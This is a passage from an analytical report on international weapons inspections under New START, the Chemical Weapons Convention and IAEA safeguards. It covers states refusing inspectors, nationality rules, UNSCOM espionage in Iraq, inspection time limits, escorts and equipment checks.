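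During the gap, OPCW inspectors continued to visit a military research centre in Syria, and the team took samples at two sites on a limited visit in April 2023. Several governments told the Security Council that the samples contained signs of chemical warfare agents that Syria had not declared. The Council also heard at its December 2023 meeting, summarised in the United Nations' *'Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies' Persist in Syria's Dossier on Dual-Use Chemical Agents*, that the 25th round had at last taken place, from 30 October to 5 November. The UN official who briefed the Council said that "all required" experts had taken part. He did not say whether they included the expert Syria had refused, so it is unclear which side gave way.

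The talks settled little, and Syria became much more cooperative only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. The new authorities issued visas, provided security escorts and gave the OPCW full access to sites and staff (Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025)). Even so, 19 of the 26 problems with the original declaration were still unresolved in June 2025. By March 2026 the OPCW had concluded that at least two sites it visited in 2025 might be ones Syria should have declared, but war in the region had put further visits on hold (Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026)).

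### New START: inspections end without a rejected inspector

New START inspections came to an end without either side using any of the treaty's few grounds for rejecting an inspector.

When the United States extended New START in February 2021, Secretary of State Antony Blinken praised the insight that on-site inspections gave into Russian forces, according to the Congressional Research Service. Inspections were paused at the time, and in 2022 the United States wanted to restart them. On 8 August 2022, Russia announced that it was temporarily exempting all its facilities from inspection under Part Five, Section I, paragraph 5 of the treaty's Protocol, which is meant for exceptional circumstances.

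Russia's foreign ministry argued that inspections had become one-sided. Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft after the invasion of Ukraine, and the ministry said that Russian inspectors also had trouble getting transit visas and that American inspectors faced neither problem. The US government answered that its sanctions did not stop Russian inspectors from traveling to the United States.

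Russia's complaint probably had some merit, because approved inspectors still have to reach the site, and the treaty could not oblige third countries to let inspectors' aircraft through. But a dispute about flights is a poor reason to close every base in the country, and Russia then postponed the meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission where the two sides could have discussed it. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and refusing to meet. Russia suspended its participation the following month.

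The United States eventually acted against inspectors as a group. In June 2023, after inspections had already stopped, it revoked the visas of Russia's New START inspectors and aircrew and the standing clearances for their aircraft, as a countermeasure to Russia's suspension of the treaty.

The narrow grounds for refusal worked as the negotiators wanted. Neither government rejected the other's best inspectors one by one, as Iran did with the IAEA's. But the narrow grounds protected only the list of inspectors. A government that wanted no inspections at all could use the exemption clause without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

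### How often do states refuse inspectors?

There appears to be no public count of refusals for the IAEA or the OPCW. Fleming said in 2007 that the details of designation are confidential between the IAEA and the state. IAEA sources told the German news agency dpa at the time that Iran's ban was unusual, but that other countries had also occasionally withdrawn designations (OpEdNews (2007)). They did not say which countries or how often.

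The same sources said that 150 inspectors remained designated for Iran after it removed the 38. If so, Iran had rejected about a fifth of the inspectors it had previously accepted. Iran is a poor guide to what is normal, because the IAEA applied safeguards in 188 countries in 2022, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), and no comparable figure exists for the others.

The disputes that become public are also unrepresentative. If a government turns down one nominee and the Agency proposes another, neither has any reason to announce it. The Agency tends to go public when a government rejects many inspectors, rejects ones the Agency can't easily replace, or seems to be rejecting them as punishment. Ordinary refusals are probably more common than the public record suggests and much less harmful than the publicized ones.

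### Has a referral ever reversed a refusal?

There is no public case of the IAEA's Board or the OPCW's Executive Council getting a rejected inspector readmitted. The clearest test came in June 2024, when the Board passed a resolution specifically asking Iran to restore the inspectors it had removed. Iran refused. In 2007 and 2010, the IAEA's Director General reported Iran's refusals to the Board and personally appealed to Iran, also without success. In Syria's case, there is no public sign that the OPCW's Director-General used the convention's referral procedure for refused inspectors, although he reported regularly to the Council on Syria.

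The Board's pressure may have made things worse in Iran. Iran's nearest thing to a concession was an offer to consider four new inspectors, which came out of Grossi's private talks and collapsed after the Board's November 2024 resolution. But Iran had promised only to consider them, and it may have used the resolution as an excuse for a refusal it had already planned.

Confidentiality may also hide some successes. If a government drops an objection because the Director General threatens to refer it to the Board, the public would see no sign that it had ever objected. Such private pressure is most likely to work on states that care about their standing with the Board. Iran had already defied the Security Council over enrichment when it rejected the 38 inspectors, so another complaint from the IAEA could add little pressure.

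## Can inspectors be excluded because of their nationality?

Both treaties and governments restrict who can serve as an inspector by nationality. New START required each side's inspectors to be its own citizens. When one state accuses another of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, citizens of those two states may not investigate, because they have an obvious stake in the result. Some governments also exclude citizens of countries they distrust. The United States does this by law for IAEA inspections on its territory, and Iraq excluded American inspectors in 1997.

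Nationality rules in a treaty apply equally to every party and have caused few disputes. Exclusions based on distrust cause more trouble because they treat an inspector's nationality as evidence about the inspector. Iraq's suspicion of the American inspectors turned out to be partly right, so its case is a good test of whether a government can learn anything useful from an inspector's nationality.

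### Nationality rules in the treaties

The citizenship rule in START I and New START had practical advantages. An inspector's own government could recall or punish her if she broke the rules. The inspected state also knew which government would receive what she learned, whereas an expert hired from a third country might have taken knowledge of missile bases home with him. Because each side had agreed to accept the other's citizens, neither could object to an inspector simply for being Russian or American.

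The OPCW hires only citizens of countries that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Senator Paul Wellstone gave this as a reason for the United States to join, warning that Americans could not become inspectors until it did (Congressional Record, 1997). The rule also means that every inspector comes from a country that has accepted the same inspections.

A stricter rule applies to challenge inspections, which a state can demand anywhere on the territory of another party it suspects of a violation. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of the Verification Annex, lets the Director-General choose the team but excludes nationals of the requesting state and the inspected state. An inspector from the accusing country might be too eager to find a violation, or might use the visit to look for unrelated secrets. One from the accused country might overlook violations, or fear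 punishment at home for reporting them. No state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the procedure is untested.

This exclusion is narrow. If Norway demanded an inspection in Chile, no Norwegian or Chilean could join the team, but a Dane could, even though Denmark is Norway's ally. Part X also asks the Director-General to draw challenge inspectors from as many regions as possible. That makes it less likely, but still possible, that the requesting state's allies will dominate a team.

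An inspected state that distrusts one member of the team can try to keep that person out of particular rooms. Paragraph 48 allows the state, in exceptional cases, to give "only individual inspectors" access to certain parts of the site. It might propose that a Swiss inspector enter a sensitive laboratory while a colleague from a rival country waits outside. This hampers the inspection much less than refusing to let the colleague into the inspected state, provided the Swiss inspector has the expertise to understand what is in the laboratory.

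### The accuser's observer

The requesting state can't put its own citizen on the team, but it can send an observer. Article IX, paragraph 12 of the convention allows the observer to be a citizen of the requesting state or of another party. The observer needs the inspected state's agreement, which it should normally give. If it refuses, the final report must record the refusal.

Under Part X, the requesting state must name the observer when it asks for the inspection. The observer travels to the same point of entry as the team and may communicate with the requesting state's embassy throughout, using equipment that the inspected state must provide. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their work and findings. The observer can also make recommendations, which the team does not have to follow. But the observer enters the site only as far as the inspected state allows. The requesting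 state pays for the observer's stay.

The accuser therefore gets a witness who could make a finding of innocence more credible at home, but the observer also creates a serious gap in confidentiality. Unlike an OPCW inspector, the observer works for the accusing government and can report to it during the inspection. The Technical Secretariat later keeps the detailed information about the suspected violation in a protected appendix to the report, but the observer may already have heard some of it from the team. A state with secrets at the site may have more reason to worry about the observer than about any of the inspectors.

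### American law on inspectors from distrusted countries

In 1997 the US Senate rejected a nationality ban for chemical weapons inspectors. Nine years later Congress adopted one for IAEA inspectors.

The ban on inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention was Condition 31 in a list of conditions that senators proposed to attach to their approval of the convention (Congressional Record, 17 April 1997). It would have required the President to reject every inspector from a country that the State Department had designated as a supporter of terrorism, or that the President had found, within the last five years, to have violated American non-proliferation law. The President would also have had to keep these inspectors out of the United States "notwithstanding" paragraph 7 of Part II of the Verification Annex, which refers excessive refusals to the OPCW's Executive Council. The drafters apparently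 expected the ban to cause trouble with the OPCW and wanted the President to enforce it anyway.

The condition's opponents replied that the United States could already reject any inspector it distrusted. One senator, in the Congressional Record for 23 April, compared this to a defence lawyer's right to dismiss a potential juror without giving a reason. The senator called the condition a "meat ax approach" that was almost certain to make other countries reject all American inspectors in advance. That would have defeated one of Washington's main reasons for joining, which was to have Americans inspect the countries it suspected. The condition would also not have excluded known spies from countries that weren't on the list.

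Wellstone expected the condition to cover China, and he also argued that American security might sometimes be better served by letting Chinese inspectors confirm for themselves that the United States was obeying the convention. This is a good argument, because a suspicious government is more likely to believe its own citizen than a foreigner. It also points to a drawback of the rule for challenge inspections, which keeps the accuser's citizens off the team even though the accuser is the government that most needs convincing.

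On 24 April the Senate voted to remove Condition 31 and then approved the convention. Opponents of the condition had prepared a substitute under which the President would tell Congress's intelligence committees the nationality of every inspector he accepted, along with any damaging information US agencies held about them. The condition's supporters refused to consider the substitute, so its opponents promised to put something more sensible into the convention's implementing law.

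That law, passed in 1998 and now section 6723 of Title 22 in the U.S. Code, contains no nationality ban. When the President considers objecting to an inspector, he must give "great weight" to a reasonable belief that the person has belonged to a terrorist group, has done something that would be a felony under American law, or would endanger the country's security or economy. No court can review his decision. He could still count nationality as part of the security risk and quietly reject every inspector from a given country. Other governments would find this harder to prove than a published ban, and so would have less reason to retaliate.

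Congress chose the published ban for nuclear inspections. Section 8162 of the same title of the U.S. Code, *IAEA inspections and visits* (2006), bars nationals of any country designated as a supporter of terrorism from entering the United States to carry out an inspection under the Additional Protocol or a related safeguards agreement. American officials must accompany inspectors at all times during inspections under the protocol. The President must also have the risks from espionage and other vulnerabilities assessed at least every five years.

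The ban doesn't breach the United States' agreements with the IAEA, which allow a state to refuse any inspector for any reason. It also does little to hinder the Agency. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the United States accepts safeguards voluntarily and can exclude activities that matter to its national security, so the Agency doesn't rely on these inspections to find out whether the country has nuclear weapons. The ban is also narrower than Condition 31, because it doesn't cover countries whose only offence is violating American non-proliferation law.

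Even so, nationality can be a crude test. The United States took Cuba off the terrorism list in 2015 and put it back in January 2021, so a Cuban inspector would have become eligible and then ineligible again without doing anything. The section also makes no exception for dual citizens. It could bar an inspector who left Iran as a child and has worked in Vienna for decades under a Canadian passport, if Iran still regards her as its citizen.

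### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran secured a milder nationality rule in its now-collapsed 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Under paragraph 67.3 of Annex I, Iran would generally accept IAEA inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, as far as its own laws allowed. It was also to increase the number of inspectors designated for the country to between 130 and 150 within nine months of the deal taking effect.

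The paragraph didn't mention Americans, but the United States and Iran have had no diplomatic relations since 1980, so Iran made no promise to accept them. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, confirmed in July 2015 that no Americans would take part in the inspections. Canadians were in the same position, because Canada had closed its embassy in Tehran in 2012.

The target added little if Iran had already accepted 150 inspectors by 2010, as its ambassador claimed. The promise about nationality may have mattered more, because Britain, France and Germany could cite it if Iran rejected their citizens again. But it was a weak promise, because "generally" allowed exceptions and Iran could still object to any individual.

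### Iraq and the Americans, 1997

The senator who warned that Condition 31 would invite retaliation wanted Americans to take the lead in finding violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention, "just as we have for UNSCOM in Iraq". Six months later, Iraq ordered the Americans in UNSCOM to leave.

The UN Security Council created UNSCOM, the United Nations Special Commission, after the 1991 Gulf War to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq had lost the war and had no right to choose its inspectors. The UN had few weapons experts of its own, so governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and usually went on paying them. The inspectors' careers still depended on those governments. Many came from the United States and Britain, which had the expertise but were also the governments most hostile to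 Iraq.

On 29 October 1997 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told the Security Council that Iraq would no longer deal with Americans in UNSCOM and gave those in the country a week to leave. He also demanded an end to the U-2 surveillance flights that the United States flew for UNSCOM. Less than a week earlier, the Council had threatened travel restrictions on Iraqi officials who obstructed inspections, but five of its fifteen members, including Russia, China and France, had abstained. Iraq may have hoped that a dispute about Americans would divide the Council further.

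Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who headed UNSCOM, refused to let Iraq decide who could inspect. He kept sending teams that included Americans, and Iraq turned those teams away. Secretary-General Kofi Annan sent three diplomats to Baghdad, without success. On 12 November the Council unanimously condemned Iraq and imposed the travel restrictions. Iraq expelled the Americans the next day, and Butler then withdrew almost all the other inspectors.

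Russia negotiated a deal in which Iraq agreed to let all the inspectors back, including the Americans, and Russia promised to work towards lifting the sanctions on Iraq. The inspectors returned on 21 November. The UN had defended its right to choose inspectors of any nationality, but it lost about three weeks of inspections, during which Iraq could have moved whatever it wanted.

The dispute resumed in January 1998, when Iraq blocked a team led by Scott Ritter, a former US Marine, complaining that it had too many Americans and Britons and that Ritter was a spy. The following month Annan and Iraq agreed that diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites. Cooperation broke down again that autumn. UNSCOM withdrew in December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and never returned.

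### What the inspectors had been doing

In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq. Some of the eavesdropping had begun as UNSCOM's own project. Iraq kept moving documents and equipment ahead of the inspectors, so UNSCOM started listening to the radio traffic of the security units it believed were organising the concealment. Those units also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could help a government find him as well as the weapons.

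In March the *Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras, and had used them to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM. American officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM to eavesdrop but said the purpose was to find forbidden weapons. Butler's predecessor, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States and other governments had tried to use the inspections to gather information outside UNSCOM's mandate, including on Saddam Hussein's movements.

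So Iraq's complaint about espionage had some basis, but Iraq may also have had other reasons for expelling the Americans. It had hidden its biological weapons programme from UNSCOM for four years, and it wanted the sanctions lifted.

Expelling the Americans would not have solved the problem either. By Ritter's account, British specialists did much of the early listening, and Israel, which had no inspectors in Iraq, helped to analyse the results. A hidden antenna, once installed, also works no matter who services the cameras. A ban would have given the United States fewer opportunities to spy, but UNSCOM would still have depended on equipment and analysis from governments that wanted to know more about Iraq than UNSCOM's mandate covered.

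### UNMOVIC: change the employer, keep the nationalities

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Resolution 1284 made UNMOVIC's staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. It also called for recruitment from as many regions as possible. The UN now paid the inspectors with money from Iraqi oil sales and trained them before they could join a team.

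UNMOVIC's head was Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer who had earlier led the IAEA. He accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that his staff give nothing in return. Americans could still serve if they worked for the UN and not for Washington. When the Council sent inspectors back to Iraq in November 2002, Resolution 1441 gave UNMOVIC and the IAEA sole authority over who served on their teams and required them to use the most qualified experts available.

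UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months, before the American-led invasion in March 2003 ended its work in Iraq. Iraq didn't expel anyone for being American this time. It is hard to know how much the new staffing rules helped, because Iraq was facing an invasion and had strong reasons to avoid an argument about inspectors. The new rules also kept UNMOVIC from borrowing a government's best missile engineer for a few weeks, as UNSCOM could. It had to recruit people willing to work for the UN, and many of them had never inspected in Iraq.

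A UN contract removes the open conflict of interest at UNSCOM, where governments paid the inspectors they lent and expected them back. An honest inspector no longer has to choose between her employer and her government. The contract can't guarantee loyalty, because an inspector can still report secretly to an intelligence service, but she can no longer describe that as routine cooperation.

### How good a test is nationality?

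Governments find nationality a convenient way to screen inspectors because they already know it. A proper background check on a foreign inspector means speaking to former employers and neighbours in a country that may not allow it. Nationality is also somewhat related to the risk of spying. Intelligence services find it easiest to recruit their own citizens, because they can appeal to their patriotism, offer them a government career or threaten their relatives at home. Some countries also impose a legal duty to help. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, for example, requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

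But a test can be informative and still be wrong about most of the people it excludes. Suppose that 20 of 200 proposed inspectors come from a rival country, and that three of the 200 are spies, two of them from the rival. These numbers are invented and favor the test, since one in ten of the rival's inspectors is a spy, compared with one in 180 of the others. Banning the rival's citizens would still remove 18 honest inspectors along with the two spies, and the third spy would get in. If the rival knew about the ban in advance, it could recruit more people from third countries, which would make the test less informative.

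Honest inspectors excluded by a nationality ban may be hard to replace. Countries with advanced weapons programmes produce most of the people who know how such programmes work, and these are often the countries the inspected state fears most. A ban is therefore likely to remove a larger share of the expertise than of the inspectors, and the loss would be greater in AI, where experts are scarce. A state that bans a rival's citizens can also expect a ban on its own citizens in return, which would end inspections under a treaty between two states.

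States that have been spied on can reasonably reply that a government that must wait for proof about a particular inspector will usually act too late. Iraq could not have proved in 1997 what the newspapers reported in 1999. Judging each inspector individually, as the critics prefer, also favors countries with large intelligence agencies. The United States can search its files for damaging information about a Chinese chemist, while a small country that fears the United States may know nothing about an American chemist except their nationality.

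This reply justifies caution about an inspector's nationality, particularly when her own government still pays her. It is a weaker justification for a blanket ban, because a state can often reduce the risk with less restrictive measures. It can ask for a mixed team, negotiate which inspector enters the most sensitive room, or insist that the treaty body employ its inspectors directly. Neither these measures nor a ban on Americans would have found the antennas in UNSCOM's camera system. Iraq would have had to examine the equipment to find them.

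## How many inspectors may come, and what do their escorts control?

A state that accepts foreign inspectors can still limit how many come, how long they stay and whom they talk to. New START set numerical limits on most of these. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the length of most visits but lets the OPCW decide how many people to send. IAEA safeguards limit the total amount of inspection per year.

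### New START: ten people, one missile

Under New START, each side could choose at most ten people from its list of 300 for an inspection. At the site, the team leader could divide them into subgroups of at least two. Myers ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that inspected Russian bases and escorted Russian inspectors at American ones. In *Implementation of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection and Escort Provisions* (2010), he told the Senate that only one team could be in the country at a time, whereas under START I the United States could have had four in Russia at once.

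Inspectors had up to 30 hours at a bomber base and 24 at a storage or training site. They had 12 hours to confirm that the other side had destroyed a missile or converted a launcher. In most cases the two sides could agree to add up to eight hours. Counting the warheads on a missile had no time limit, because the base's crew had to open the missile safely first. Having no limit also meant that the base could not prevent the count by working slowly.

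An American team started with a chief, a deputy, a weapons specialist and two linguists, which left only five of the ten places for other experts. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* required only two members to speak the host's language. If a team with two Russian speakers split into five pairs, at least three pairs would have had to rely on the escort's interpreters.

Small teams and short visits were enough because the inspectors' main job was to count. When they arrived at a missile base, the escort told them how many warheads each missile carried. The team leader then chose one missile, and the crew opened its front section and covered the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The counts were meant to deter either side from loading more warheads than it had declared, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New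 START Fact Sheet* (2017).

Each side could make ten such inspections a year, some of them at bomber bases. Suppose that all ten went to missile bases and that one missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one violation in the first year and a 96 percent chance over three years. If only one missile in a hundred carried an undeclared warhead, the first-year chance would fall to about 10 percent, but cheating on that scale would hardly change the balance between two arsenals of 1,550 warheads.

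The treaty also limited repeat visits, so a side could use its ten inspections to visit no more than two bases twice in a year. This made it harder to study one base closely. In 2010 the treaty covered 35 sites in Russia and 17 in the United States. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argued that the new inspections, though fewer than under START I, would be more comprehensive and reach a larger share of Russian sites.

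Inspectors can finish a count quickly. In 2009, under START I, a ten-member Russian-led team needed about eight hours at Dyess Air Force Base in Texas to check that its B-1B bombers could not carry nuclear cruise missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians Are Coming*. Short visits are a much bigger handicap when inspectors have to work out a laboratory's real purpose, because they may need several kinds of expert and time to follow up on inconsistent answers.

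### Chemical plants: a day or four

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets no maximum team size in its general rules. For challenge inspections, the convention limits the team to the "minimum necessary", and the OPCW's Director-General decides the number. The UK government's guide for chemical firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, tells firms to expect two to four inspectors, or up to six if the team will take samples.

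The time limit depends on the chemicals. Inspectors may spend as long as they need at a plant that makes the most dangerous chemicals, which have almost no peaceful use. They get 96 hours if the plant handles toxic chemicals with limited commercial uses, and 24 hours if it makes chemicals that industry uses in bulk. A challenge inspection may last 84 hours, with a larger team working around the clock.

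A 24-hour visit is tight for inspectors who arrive with "little, if any, knowledge" of the plant. They tour the site, look at the production units and then check a year of records to see whether what the plant made and bought equals what it used, sold, threw away and still has. In a 96-hour inspection, they check three years of records. They can stay longer only if the inspected state agrees.

But a state that refuses extra time risks having an "uncertainty" recorded in the inspectors' report. Inspectors may record one if they can't make the quantities add up because records are missing, or can't rule out banned production because they saw too little of the site. The British guide warns that this suggests to every other member that the state is breaking the convention. In Britain, the company could also face prosecution. An honest state therefore has a good reason to help inspectors finish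 their work.

### IAEA: a yearly allowance

Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA must keep routine inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards require. A site with very little nuclear material gets at most one routine inspection a year. Larger sites are subject to a yearly maximum counted in person-days, where a person-day is one inspector at the site for up to eight hours. Each reactor adds 50 person-days to its country's maximum.

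Plants that handle plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 percent, have a higher maximum of 30 × √E person-days, and this maximum is never below 450. E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to material more useful for bombs. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, while a tonne of uranium enriched to 4 percent counts as only 1.6. A plant with 400 kilograms of plutonium can therefore add at most 600 person-days, and one with 1,600 kilograms, four times as much, can add at most 1,200, only twice as many.

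The Agency can use 600 person-days by sending two people on 300 days or six people on 100. It can therefore send the same inspectors back until they know a plant well, as it did in Iran before Iran excluded many of them. Inspectors who return for years also remember more than those who come once, which is a drawback for the inspected state. If a state thinks the Agency is concentrating too much on particular plants, it can ask for consultations, but it has no right to stop the visits.

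### Who may talk to the staff

New START gave escorts the most control. Escorts supervised the inspectors from arrival to departure and decided how they travelled. Inspectors could communicate with the base's staff only through the escort. They had the right to contact their embassy throughout their stay, but the inspected side supplied and controlled the equipment, so these conversations could have been monitored.

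The escorts also had to answer questions that came up during the inspection, and one of them had to be available at all times, at least by telephone. If the inspectors still had doubts about an object or a building, the inspected side had to photograph it at their request. Some escorts had to come from the base itself, because its staff knew the hazards and security rules there.

These restrictions would severely hamper many inspections, but they did little harm to New START's, because a mechanic's opinion adds little to a count of warheads. Each government also wanted to keep the other's officers away from its own personnel.

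Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, escorts accompany inspectors only if the inspected state asks for them. The escorts sit in on interviews and can challenge questions, which makes staff less candid, but inspectors still hear from the people who do the work. Inspectors can notice when two employees contradict each other or when someone looks to the escort before answering, which they couldn't do if the escort answered every question.

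IAEA safeguards give the state the right to send representatives with the inspectors, provided the representatives do not delay or impede the work (INFCIRC/153, paragraph 89). That paragraph does not require inspectors to speak through the escort, but INFCIRC/153 gives them no express right to interview staff. The activities it lists, such as examining records, measuring material and checking instruments, suit an inspection that is mostly about accounting. Inspectors can still learn important information from casual conversation. The IAEA learned of the pyroprocessing research in Iran in 2010 because someone at the laboratory mentioned it to inspectors.

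Unannounced inspections make the right to an escort harder to use, because the state has to keep someone ready to accompany the inspectors. If that person is late, paragraph 89 seems to entitle the inspectors to start anyway, because waiting would delay them. Otherwise the state could remove the surprise by sending an escort late.

### How governments organise escorts

The United States built its escort service for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which it and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. A new agency selected and trained the escorts in the spring of 1988, according to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Each team had a chief, a deputy, linguists and missile specialists, and practised on mock inspections in April and May. The real inspections began on 1 July, and in the next 60 days Soviet teams carried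 out 31 and American teams 114.

Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard lieutenant who interpreted for American inspectors, expected their Soviet escorts to be formal and was surprised that they "went out of their way to show us everything". She found the waiting harder, recalling that inspectors sat in airports with "no control of when you would go" and learned to be patient.

Myers's agency took over this work in 1998. Its New START escort teams had the same core of five as its inspection teams, plus staff from the inspected base. The escorts watched the Russians and arranged their flights, lodging, meals and interpreting. To qualify, escorts studied the treaty, took part in mock inspections and went before a certification board. In a full rehearsal, one of the agency's teams played the Russians while another escorted them. At a mock inspection at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, the agency's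 staff examined three B-52 bombers, their weapons and several empty hangars (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Barksdale Prepares for Russian Inspections*).

When the same agency does both jobs, escorts can learn what a trained visitor notices from colleagues who have inspected Russian bases. Staff also have to maintain these skills. In 2021, when the pandemic had already stopped inspections for more than a year, the agency's California office said that it held regular exercises and kept its own certified interpreters (Conrad, 2021, *The last levee*).

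Britain usually assigns two officials from the energy department and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down to escort OPCW inspectors. A normal inspection team has two to four members, so there is roughly one government escort per inspector, and the company provides guides as well. The adviser is valuable because someone without scientific training may not be able to tell whether a question about a reaction is relevant. Before the inspectors leave, the escorts and the company read the draft report and can suggest changes if it contains business secrets.

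The British guide advises companies to cover equipment or restrict access only when they have to. It warns that doing so routinely will make inspectors suspicious and lead to more questions. The advice suggests that British officials have seen too much secrecy backfire, since companies might expect their own government to encourage it.

The convention makes escorts optional, but an Indian law of 2000 requires an officer to accompany OPCW inspectors, observe their work and clear up any ambiguity. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual for these officers from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, makes them responsible for travel arrangements and for keeping the inspection within its mandate. They must also protect the plant's confidential information while removing the inspectors' doubts. These duties conflict whenever only confidential information would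 remove a doubt, and the officer must then negotiate managed access.

### What escorts can protect, obstruct and learn

Treaty inspectors have a right to enter sites whose ordinary security is designed to keep strangers out. *Preparing Arms Control Treaty Inspection* (1998) points out that they walk past "our fences, alarms and guards", so a site has to rely on planning and escorts instead.

American counterintelligence advice about foreign visitors in general suggests what escorts watch for. The Defense Security Service, which helped protect secrets held by contractors, advised hosts to keep every visitor in sight and to debrief escorts afterwards about any probing questions. The Association of American Universities' *Foreign Visits* describes the "wandering visitor", who slips away while a large delegation distracts the escort. It also describes "peppering", in which visitors ask several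 employees the same question. Each employee may give away only a little and never learn what the others said, but an escort who hears all the conversations can spot the pattern.

But a good inspector also asks several people the same question, because their answers should agree if they are telling the truth. The escort can't easily tell whether she is checking a declaration or collecting secrets. If he stops her, it is hard for her to know whether he is protecting a secret or hiding a violation.

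Escorts can obstruct an inspection without openly refusing anything, by taking a slow road, translating badly or answering before the employee does. Treaties limit some of this with deadlines. Under New START, escorts had to bring inspectors to the site within 24 hours of learning which one they had chosen. Within an hour of the choice, the base had to stop moving missiles and anything big enough to hide one, so a long drive gave it little chance to remove evidence. Deadlines don't prevent vague answers, though. Inspectors can only press for a clearer answer and record the vague one in their report.

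Escorts also learn from the inspectors. If a team walks past the main buildings to an unremarkable shed, the inspected state will wonder whether a satellite or an informant gave it away. The debriefing that helps a state detect spying also reveals what the inspectors suspect, and a cheating state can use this to hide the evidence better or look for an informant. Inspectors can disguise their interest by asking about several buildings or choosing some at random, but a 24-hour visit leaves little time for this. Inspectors learn from the escorts too, since a quick objection to a question suggests that the subject is sensitive.

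### The searches at Natanz

In 2021, security checks on IAEA inspectors in Iran led to complaints of harassment. An explosion that April had damaged machines at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. Iran blamed Israel, tightened security, and restricted inspectors' access to the underground plant until July.

In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Iranian guards at Natanz had physically harassed several female inspectors since June (Norman 2021). One diplomat told the paper of at least four incidents, and another of five to seven. The incidents allegedly included inappropriate touching and orders to remove clothing, according to Dawn's *IAEA complains to Iran over harassment of women inspectors*.

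The IAEA confirmed incidents during security checks of its inspectors in Iran and called them "unacceptable", but it did not describe them or say whether the inspectors were women (The Algemeiner's *IAEA Calls Iran’s Treatment of Watchdog’s Inspectors ‘Unacceptable’* (2021)). It said Iran had explained its stricter security and that there had been no more incidents since the Agency complained. The United States told other governments on the Board that inspectors "continue to experience inappropriate harassment". Iran's ambassador replied that his country had tightened security "reasonably".

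The worst details come from anonymous diplomats, but the IAEA called what happened unacceptable, which it probably would not have done over a routine search. It also had reasons to play the matter down. Two days before the story appeared, Grossi was in Tehran negotiating permission to service the Agency's monitoring equipment, according to The Iran Primer (2021).

Iran had good reason to search people entering a plant that someone had apparently just sabotaged, but the need for searches does not explain why guards would touch inspectors inappropriately. In 2019, Iran had briefly held a female inspector and taken her travel papers, later saying it feared she was carrying "suspicious material".

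An inspector who is harassed may ask not to go back, which removes her without any formal objection. There is no public evidence that any of these women did so, but the risk is reason enough for a treaty to regulate searches as well as escorts. Paragraph 89 forbids a state's representatives to impede inspectors, but it sets no rules for how guards may search them. The two sides could agree in advance on which scanners guards will use, and require that an officer of the same sex as the inspector conduct any hand search, with another inspector present. Guards could still look for explosives, and an inspector who objected to a search would have a witness and could cite the rule.

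## What may inspectors carry, photograph, write down and take away?

Treaties regulate searches of an inspector's equipment much more closely than searches of the inspector. One reason is that an instrument can collect secrets without its operator's knowledge, as the relay equipment for UNSCOM's cameras did in Iraq. Treaties also control what leaves the site in photographs, notes, samples and reports. A government can guard against most of these risks by having its own officials take the photographs and samples, but the inspectors then need a way to know that these are genuine.

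### Checking the equipment

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference, a regular meeting of all the parties, approves in advance a list of equipment that inspectors may bring. Under paragraph 28 of Part II of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the Technical Secretariat keeps this equipment in its custody, calibrates it and protects it against tampering. Under paragraph 27, the inspected state may not restrict any approved item that the Secretariat considers necessary for the inspection.

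The check at the point of entry is therefore mainly to confirm that the equipment matches the list for that inspection. In Britain, according to the UK government's guide, the equipment arrives in sealed bags. The government's technical adviser and one of the inspectors compare the contents with the list, and they may put on new seals for the journey to the plant. Paragraph 29 also covers equipment leaving the country, so the state can notice if a device has been left behind.

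A state that thinks an analyser is too powerful has to object when the Conference considers the list of approved equipment, not when the analyser arrives at the airport. This protects inspectors from last-minute excuses. Something hidden inside a genuine device with genuine documents would probably still pass the check, so the state has to trust that the Secretariat guards its equipment better than UNSCOM did.

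New START gave the inspected side more power. It could impound any item it judged capable of functions unrelated to the inspection. The item stayed in storage at the point of entry until the team went home, and the two governments could dispute the decision in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Almost any modern electronic device has functions unrelated to an inspection, so this rule could have severely hampered a team that depended on electronics. New START teams mostly used simpler equipment. They brought flashlights, adhesive tape, measuring tapes, two compasses, two pocket calculators, a hundred tamper-proof seals and ten dosimeters to record their own exposure to radiation.

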